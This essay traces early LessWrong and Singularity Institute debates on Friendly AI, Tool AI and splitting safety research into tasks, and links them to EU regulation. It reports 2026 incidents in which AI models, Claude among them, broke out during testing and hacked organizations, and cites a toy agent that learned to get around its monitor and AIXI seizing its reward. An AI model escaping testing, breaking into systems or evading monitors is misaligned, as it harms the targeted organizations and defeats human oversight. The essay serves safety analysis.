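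Capacity is a weak point for the European Commission's AI Office. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies around the world. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organization Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

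The resemblance is weaker for certificates. The Act's provisions for them are in its chapter on "high-risk" systems, those used for sensitive purposes. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The most advanced general-purpose models therefore have no official "safe AI" mark to advertise.

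The first test of the new powers concerns the summer 2026 break-ins. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, and Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. But the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape at that stage. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. The 2012 commenter wanted regulators to make "projects" attend to risk, and a project can do damage well before it has a product. If the exemption protects the companies here, the Act will have a gap for testing that the 2012 proposal did not have.

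The last institution proposed was an investment fund. Its proposer had savings to invest in Friendly AGI but could find no way to do so. The fund would let the public invest in a pool of relatively safe AGI designs, and SI would rate their safety, building on Maxwell's research guidelines. The proposer expected AGI research to take off regardless and wanted the safer designs to advance faster than the rest.

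Someone asked what business model would convince investors, and whether it amounted to adding "and it will be FAI" to the usual pitch. The proposer answered that AGI companies usually began by making money from a narrower application. DeepMind seemed to be starting with AI for social games and Vicarious with computer vision. Peter Thiel's group had invested in both, and Thiel knew about Friendliness, so the proposer assumed their pitches had contained something more, but could only speculate about what. Muehlhauser asked the proposer to email him about the idea.

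The answer explains how an AGI company might earn money but gives investors no reason to choose a safer one. SI's ratings would have to give them that reason, and in 2012 nobody knew how to rate an AGI design for safety. The fund could also have sped up the competition. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* warned that any project that showed something like progress could easily get money for a few hundred more person-years of work. Investors did later put large sums into Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-focused, and its Claude was one of the models that broke out in 2026.

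### Whether intelligence needs goals about the world

The thread's strongest dissent began as a reply to the toy escape model. The commenter used "material utilitarianism" to mean a design in which an AI chooses actions by their effect on something in the physical world, such as the number of paperclips. The commenter said that SI treated this as the definition of intelligence and that almost nobody else did. The commenter argued that no one has a formal definition of "number of paperclips", that writing one looks very difficult, and that a factory can use computers to make paperclips without it. The commenter added that the design is obviously dangerous, so there is little point in warning researchers who are not trying to build it. The commenter concluded that if anyone was dangerous, it was SI, which saw a very dangerous way of structuring intelligence as the only way.

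The commenter's main example was an oracle asked how to make a cake. A useful oracle would find out what the person doesn't know and tell them. According to the commenter, SI thought the oracle would instead adopt the existence of a cake as its goal and might manipulate the person into baking one. The commenter objected that people would find such a machine annoying long before they found it frightening. It would also still need a part that does the useful work, and its builders could keep that part and leave out the rest.

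The commenter argued similarly that a system that changes the world to make its predictions come true must first work out what each change would cause. It therefore contains a predictor that does not try to change anything, which is the part people want. The commenter argued that someone building only that part would not build the whole system by accident, just as someone building a fishing boat does not end up with an aircraft carrier. Karnofsky had just made a related case for "Tool AI", which displays plans for people to judge, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

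In *The Friendly AI Game*, one player proposed an oracle whose "only desire" was to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. Others replied that it would turn the solar system into a computer, or alter humans so that they asked easy questions as fast as possible. Both disasters depend on the desire, and a machine that simply computes an answer when asked has no reason to cause either. But players also described disasters that do not depend on it, in which a villain asks how to destroy the world or people follow the answer to a badly worded question about human welfare.

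Muehlhauser's own list of open problems, *So You Want to Save the World*, included the question of whether to aim for something like an oracle instead of Friendly AI, so the charge that SI saw only one way to build an AI is overstated.

The argument about leaving out the dangerous part is convincing for a machine that engineers assemble from components they understand, but much less convincing for a neural network. Training adjusts an enormous number of values together until the network scores well, and nobody decides which components it will contain. The network may contain a harmless predictor, but the network's makers may not know how to extract it.

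*How would a language model become goal seeking*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how a translation system might come to steer conversations towards the weather because this improves its score. The system would have no conscious goals and would affect the world only through people's responses to its output. This could happen only if training rewarded the system for results that its own output had influenced, which is not the case when a model learns purely by predicting a fixed body of text.

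The commenter expected builders to leave out whatever would make an AI run amok, because it would be unnecessary. The break-ins of 2026 are strong evidence against this. Companies gave their systems the ability to act because customers want them to do work as well as explain it, and that ability was enough for a break-in. As far as anyone has reported, neither company set out to attack the organizations its models hacked.

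But the incidents don't show that intelligence works the way the commenter said SI imagined it. An agent can break into a company's systems without caring about any state of the physical world, because it pursues an assigned task by whatever route works. I think the commenter was right that a capable AI need not have goals like making paperclips, but wrong to think that this made it safe. The agent in Armstrong's grid had no model of its surroundings, let alone wishes about them, and it still learned to get around its monitor.

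## Dividing Friendly AI research into tasks

Several proposals in the 2012 thread, such as the research guidelines and the safety ratings, relied on theory that nobody had developed yet. Outsiders could help develop it only if someone could divide the work into tasks that a newcomer could finish. In December 2010, a year and a half before Maxwell's thread, people on LessWrong had argued about whether this was possible.

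### Tasks and problems

The argument used a distinction between tasks and problems from an earlier post by the user Alicorn. Making a peanut butter sandwich is a task for someone who has the ingredients, tools and know-how, but a problem for someone who lacks any of these, such as the bread. Treating a problem as a task makes it slower to solve. Another user, HughRistik, applied this to dating, saying that many people can't "just" find a partner because they don't know the steps.

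People on the forum used "taskification" to mean turning a problem into tasks by working out the missing steps. The user multifoliaterose asked whether anyone had done this for Friendly AI. As far as they could tell, nobody had divided the problem finely enough for researchers to make systematic progress. They therefore doubted that the research was a cost-effective way to reduce the risk of human extinction, but said they were open to changing their mind.

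They had more doubts about Friendliness than about AI. They said they knew little about AGI but could imagine how work on it might begin. AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an agent, predicts what it will observe by weighing all the programs that could have produced its observations so far, and chooses its actions accordingly. Researchers had a rough approximation of AIXI that ran on real computers. It might need far too much computing power to reach human level, but ingenious tricks might reduce the amount needed.

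multifoliaterose saw no comparable way to begin on getting an AGI to recognize humans as beings that matter. The code would depend on how the AGI represented the world, which nobody knew. Someone would then still have to make the AGI care about the humans it recognized. They compared Yudkowsky's idea of a Friendly AI to the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of surrounding a star with structures to collect its energy. Both are easy enough to describe, with almost all of the engineering missing.

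They thought it more promising to work towards emulating a trusted, intelligent person's brain in software. Carl Shulman, an SI researcher, had suggested that emulated people might gain control over the pace of AI development and then spend billions of subjective years designing safe AI. One opponent replied that engineers did not build aeroplanes by scanning birds, and that somebody would reach AGI by an easier route first. Emulation would also leave the Friendliness problem undivided, though it would give researchers more time to work on it.

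Another commenter wrote that in 1939 nobody knew whether an atom could be split, and that six years later atomic bombs had killed huge numbers of civilians. multifoliaterose looked up the history and found that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of practical atomic energy as "moonshine". This persuaded them to give less weight to expert pessimism, but they still thought that research without a convincing agenda had almost no chance.

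The commenter's date supports multifoliaterose's argument. Physicists had split uranium by the start of 1939, which gave them specific tasks, such as measuring how many neutrons each split released to help determine whether a chain reaction was possible. Friendly AI in 2010 was more like atomic energy in 1933, when nobody could have planned how to reach the discovery of fission five years later.

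### A recipe in three steps

One commenter found it "very easy" to outline a recipe for Friendly AI:

1. Use cognitive neuroscience to find out what humans value and how they think about the nature of morality.
2. Automate that way of thinking and apply it to the values from step 1, to arrive at an ideal of behaviour.
3. Design an AGI and give it that ideal as its goal.

The commenter said this research programme had many concrete tasks that still needed to be done. multifoliaterose suggested writing some of them down.

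The recipe does poorly on the sandwich test. Neuroscientists can run experiments on how people choose, but a brain scan does not separate a person's values from their habits and mistakes. Someone has to supply a rule for telling them apart, and that is a large part of the original question. Step 2 needs a theory of how a set of values would change according to its own ideals. The commenter called this "reflective decision theory" and said it did not exist yet. The commenter also thought that several such theories were possible, and that researchers should work out from the human brain which one to use. But there might be several ways to do that too, and the commenter counted finding out where this regress stops as part of the research. Step 3 requires an AGI that can take a goal in this form, which is where multifoliaterose had got stuck.

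Another participant objected to basing anything on how people think about the nature of morality, since most people's ideas about it are confused. The participant did see a use for philosophers. An AI can learn what people want by watching them, but it can't learn to care that way, so its designers have to build that in first.

The recipe mostly renames the problems and puts them in order. The order is somewhat useful because a neuroscientist could see where their work might fit. But someone assigned step 2 would not know how to start.

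A different commenter proposed approaching the problem through decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Researchers would first work out what information defines a decision problem, then how to extract that information from a particular agent such as a human, and finally how to build an efficient algorithm that makes decisions on the human's behalf. multifoliaterose thought the later stages were still too vague, and added that almost any basic science could lead to Friendly AI by some path. For example, solid-state physics might produce cheap technology, which would calm political unrest and so make armies more willing to take precautions with AI. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but the objection is fair, because people who divide up a problem need to show that the pieces lead to the goal as well as that someone can do them.

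The first item on Yudkowsky's theoretical to-do list was a decision theory that could reason about changing the part of itself that makes the changes. Some of the people who had thought most about the subject disagreed about whether this belonged on the list. multifoliaterose classed it as general AI research, and someone replied that it would make little sense for a person who only wanted a powerful machine. A third participant had set self-modification aside by treating an AI as something that takes a single action, and was told that this ignored the issue and hoped the AI would handle it.

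### Lists kept private

A member of SI's visiting fellows programme told multifoliaterose that people there were already creating a roadmap. They had lists of hundreds of problems and of fields that might be relevant. They preferred to work quietly, partly because readers might mistake the fellows' work for SI's own and partly because they had not decided what security precautions were sensible.

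One reader was furious that SI's circle had hundreds of subproblems and was hiding them from LessWrong. The fellow answered that they did not know which of the subproblems needed solving, or whether they had phrased them correctly. The fellow called the lists "quarter-done brainstorming sessions" and hoped to start posting open problems in a few months. By this description, the lists were far from taskification, because most of the work is deciding which subproblems matter, and that had not yet been done.

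A former fellow remembered trying to push people towards this kind of planning. The usual reaction was that they should leave all thinking about Friendliness to Yudkowsky.

multifoliaterose thought secrecy made little sense. The study of AGI was primitive, SI was unlikely to build the first AGI alone, and Friendliness research would not do much to speed up unfriendly AI. The last of these claims is doubtful, since Friendliness research and dangerous research overlap. But secrecy had a more certain cost, since nobody outside could work on a problem they had never seen.

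When SI did name some subproblems in public, a reader complained that they were too vague for even the best researchers to make progress on. SI conceded that one paragraph of English was bound to be unsatisfactory, but said that people were making progress, and pointed to recent papers by Daniel Dewey, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and by Bill Hibbard on how to design an agent that has preferences about the external world. Hibbard's paper is better evidence that the problem can be divided than any list of subproblems, because he was a critic of SI and still managed to work on a piece of it.

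### Open problems and workshops

Muehlhauser became an intern at SI in April 2011, and one of his first suggestions was a technical document called *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, part of his 2012 series for donors, he wrote that people who came to think Friendly AI was important would first ask about the technical research agenda, little of which SI had explained. His *So You Want to Save the World* sorted the questions into safe designs, safe goals and strategy, but many of the problems it listed contained dozens of smaller ones, and part of the work was often to define the problem.

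One way to produce the document was for Yudkowsky to spend a month writing posts about the open problems, which a research team would then spend several months putting into academic form. Muehlhauser estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000. He also wanted to keep much of the agenda secret, for the same sort of reason that one might not publish the DNA of a dangerous virus.

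Supporters of open problems had an encouraging precedent in mathematics. *Hack Away at the Edges*, another LessWrong post, describes how the mathematician Timothy Gowers chose a difficult unsolved problem and invited anyone to help solve it in the comments on his blog. The first comment came seven hours later, from the mathematician Jozsef Solymosi. According to *Open Problems*, the problem was "probably solved" after seven weeks, and the participants published papers under the shared name D.H.J. Polymath.

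Gowers had an exact statement to prove, and the participants could all recognize a proof, but this was not a task in Alicorn's sense because nobody knew the steps. Friendly AI had few problems defined this clearly. One forum contributor hoped that philosophical questions could be put in this form, as when Claude Shannon made information measurable. Another was tired of hearing that Friendly AI would need "new fundamental math", and thought that existing mathematics could express most problems. They agreed that somebody had to clarify the questions first.

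SI, by then renamed MIRI, tried to do this at workshops. In a 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be dealing with Friendliness on its own, so MIRI had to. Its strategy was to use workshops to bring together people who could map out all the theoretical problems, and to find the money to fund them. MIRI hoped to leave most community-building to the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit. But Yudkowsky still had to write up the open problems, sixteen months after Muehlhauser had estimated what the job would cost.

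A workshop in November 2012 had shown what a piece of the problem could look like once somebody made it precise. An AI that rewrites itself needs to reason about its own reasoning, and logic puts obstacles in the way. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal system able to do arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The researchers asked whether a system could come close by using probabilities. Write P(φ) for the probability that the system gives to a sentence φ. They wanted the system to know its own probabilities in this sense, for any rational numbers a and b:

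if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues proved that a consistent set of probabilities with this property exists. If P(φ) lies in such a range, the system can be certain that it does, but it can't always be certain of the exact value, which avoids Tarski's contradiction. The proof gives no practical way to calculate the probabilities.

A mathematician could work on that question without first settling what humans value. The objection about solid-state physics still applies, since a good theorem about self-reference may have little to do with the AI that someone eventually builds. MIRI published a full technical agenda at the end of 2014, four years after multifoliaterose asked for one. The announcement, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, lists how an AI could learn human values as one of the problems. It argues that theoretical research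 already possible at the time would make safe systems easier to design later.

Having tasks would not have been enough. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one person warned that smart people often break a problem into tasks and then never do them. Muehlhauser's experience with volunteers suggests that SI had this difficulty too.

### Maxwell's summary of the Tool AI reply

Karnofsky's Tool AI, which would only display plans, seemed to avoid the need for much of this theory. He compared it to Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. He sketched a program that would turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes, predict the outcome of every possible action, and report the action with the best score.

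Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) identifies four things in this sketch that nobody knew how to make a program do: understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search through far more plans than it can check, and explain its choice. Karnofsky had presented these unsolved problems as though they were tasks, much as the commenter had with the three-step recipe.

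Maxwell condensed the reply into five main points. He was summarizing Yudkowsky's argument and did not necessarily agree with all of it.

The first was that SI could be worth having even if Tool AI was the right approach, because building a safe Tool AI takes similar skills and could reuse much of SI's work. Maxwell added that a superintelligent tool would be harder to build, since its makers would have to stop it from improving itself. This simplifies what Yudkowsky wrote. He thought it unlikely that anyone could build such a tool without self-improvement, but said that doing so would remove one part of the safety work.

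The next claim was that Tool AI is not simple. The AI can't evaluate every plan, so it has to use rules of thumb to find good ones, and the user may not be able to understand its reasons. Nobody knew how to represent the user's wishes well enough either. Maxwell also mentioned a self-fulfilling prediction that harms the user. In Yudkowsky's example, which he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

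The third point was that Tool AI was not the obvious way to build AGI. Few, if any, leading thinkers had chosen it as their favourite idea. Most software also acts without asking for approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix. A commenter objected that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins both thought tool AI the most likely approach. This objection weakens only the claim about experts. The AI agents that companies now sell fit Yudkowsky's expectation better than Karnofsky's.

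The fourth point, that full-time Friendliness researchers are worth having, matters most for dividing up the work. Maxwell gave these reasons:

- Someone has to check whether proposals such as Tool AI are sound.
- It would be difficult to program an AI to do the philosophy, and people would have no way to know that its answers were right.
- The researchers need whatever expertise safe AI turns out to require, which is broader than Karnofsky had assumed.
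- The problems are tricky enough that laypeople should be slow to draw conclusions.

Yudkowsky compared these researchers to professionals who price interest-rate options, and to Karnofsky, who specialized in judging charities. He said they look at a design's equations and see what it would do in the real world. They would notice from AIXI's equations, for example, that it would try to seize control of its reward.

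This is a good argument for having specialists, but not for employing them at SI. It also suggests a limit on dividing the research into tasks. If the main skill is noticing what could go wrong anywhere in a design, a dozen people who each know one piece may all miss a fault in how the pieces interact.

Maxwell reported Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky's pessimism. Karnofsky had put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a Friendly AI design. Yudkowsky answered that the difficulties were big and subtle but finite, and asked where Karnofsky got the figure. He did not think a proof guaranteed safety, and he thought most of the work was in choosing the right thing to prove.

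One commenter doubted that "finite" was reassuring, because hackers had recently chained 14 bugs together to break into Google's Chrome browser, and an AGI would be at least as complex. The comparison is reasonable, since a finite problem can still be too hard for people to solve. Yudkowsky himself said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses, but it had neither.

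Yudkowsky does seem to have endorsed Maxwell's summary, as Maxwell announced at the top of it. One commenter called the summary "pretty good", and the next jokingly asked that commenter whether they had written ten times too much, which makes sense only if the first commenter was Yudkowsky. But the summary leaves out the worked examples that Yudkowsky had used to show why the subject needs specialists. Another reader compared the debate to watching politicians argue, because each point sounded sensible and there was no way to judge between them.

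### Theory and experiment

Karnofsky still thought that experiments would get further than a theory of Friendliness worked out in advance. He had argued this to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011). He said that designing safety tools so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage. He felt like someone with a terminal disease, who can't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure.

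In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described how the experiments might go. Someone with an efficient version of AIXI could have it print its plan without acting on it, ask it about the effects, and adjust the program until the plan looked safe. People would then carry out the plan by other means and automate more of the process only once the AI had been reliable for some time.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not even represent the kind of goal Karnofsky wanted. AIXI can aim for certain sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, but not for a state of the outside world, because it predicts its inputs with a huge mixture of programs and nobody knows what the programs' internal workings refer to. He suggested starting with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The challenge is to specify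 an agent that tries to make gliders rather than just see signs of them, without telling it in advance what its world is made of. The agent may have unlimited computing power.

This problem was still unsolved, but it was a much better task to give a stranger than "make the AI care about humans", because it required no theory of ethics and people could examine a proposed answer mathematically. The problem also supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument, since Karnofsky's experimenters would have needed an answer before they could give their AI a goal about the world.

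Maxwell himself defended theory in 2015, when a critic wanted researchers to resolve disagreements about AI risk by experiment. Maxwell agreed that this was great when possible, but said nobody could run a randomized trial of whether universes with a MIRI in them turn out better. He warned that people who insist on experiments may neglect important questions that are hard to test, like someone who searches for lost keys only under the streetlight. Researchers also can't learn from experiments which hypotheses are worth testing. He expected AI safety to resemble cryptography, where he thought theory was more likely to be useful.

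The randomized trial is too strict a standard. A researcher can test whether a learning agent evades its monitor without measuring MIRI's effect on the universe. Maxwell allowed for such work and thought people might be neglecting useful experiments. For instance, someone could look at many early AGI designs and try to make each a little safer. He also suggested going through the claims in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and estimating what fraction researchers could test cheaply. That was a task in Alicorn's sense, and a volunteer with a copy of the book could have started it the same day.
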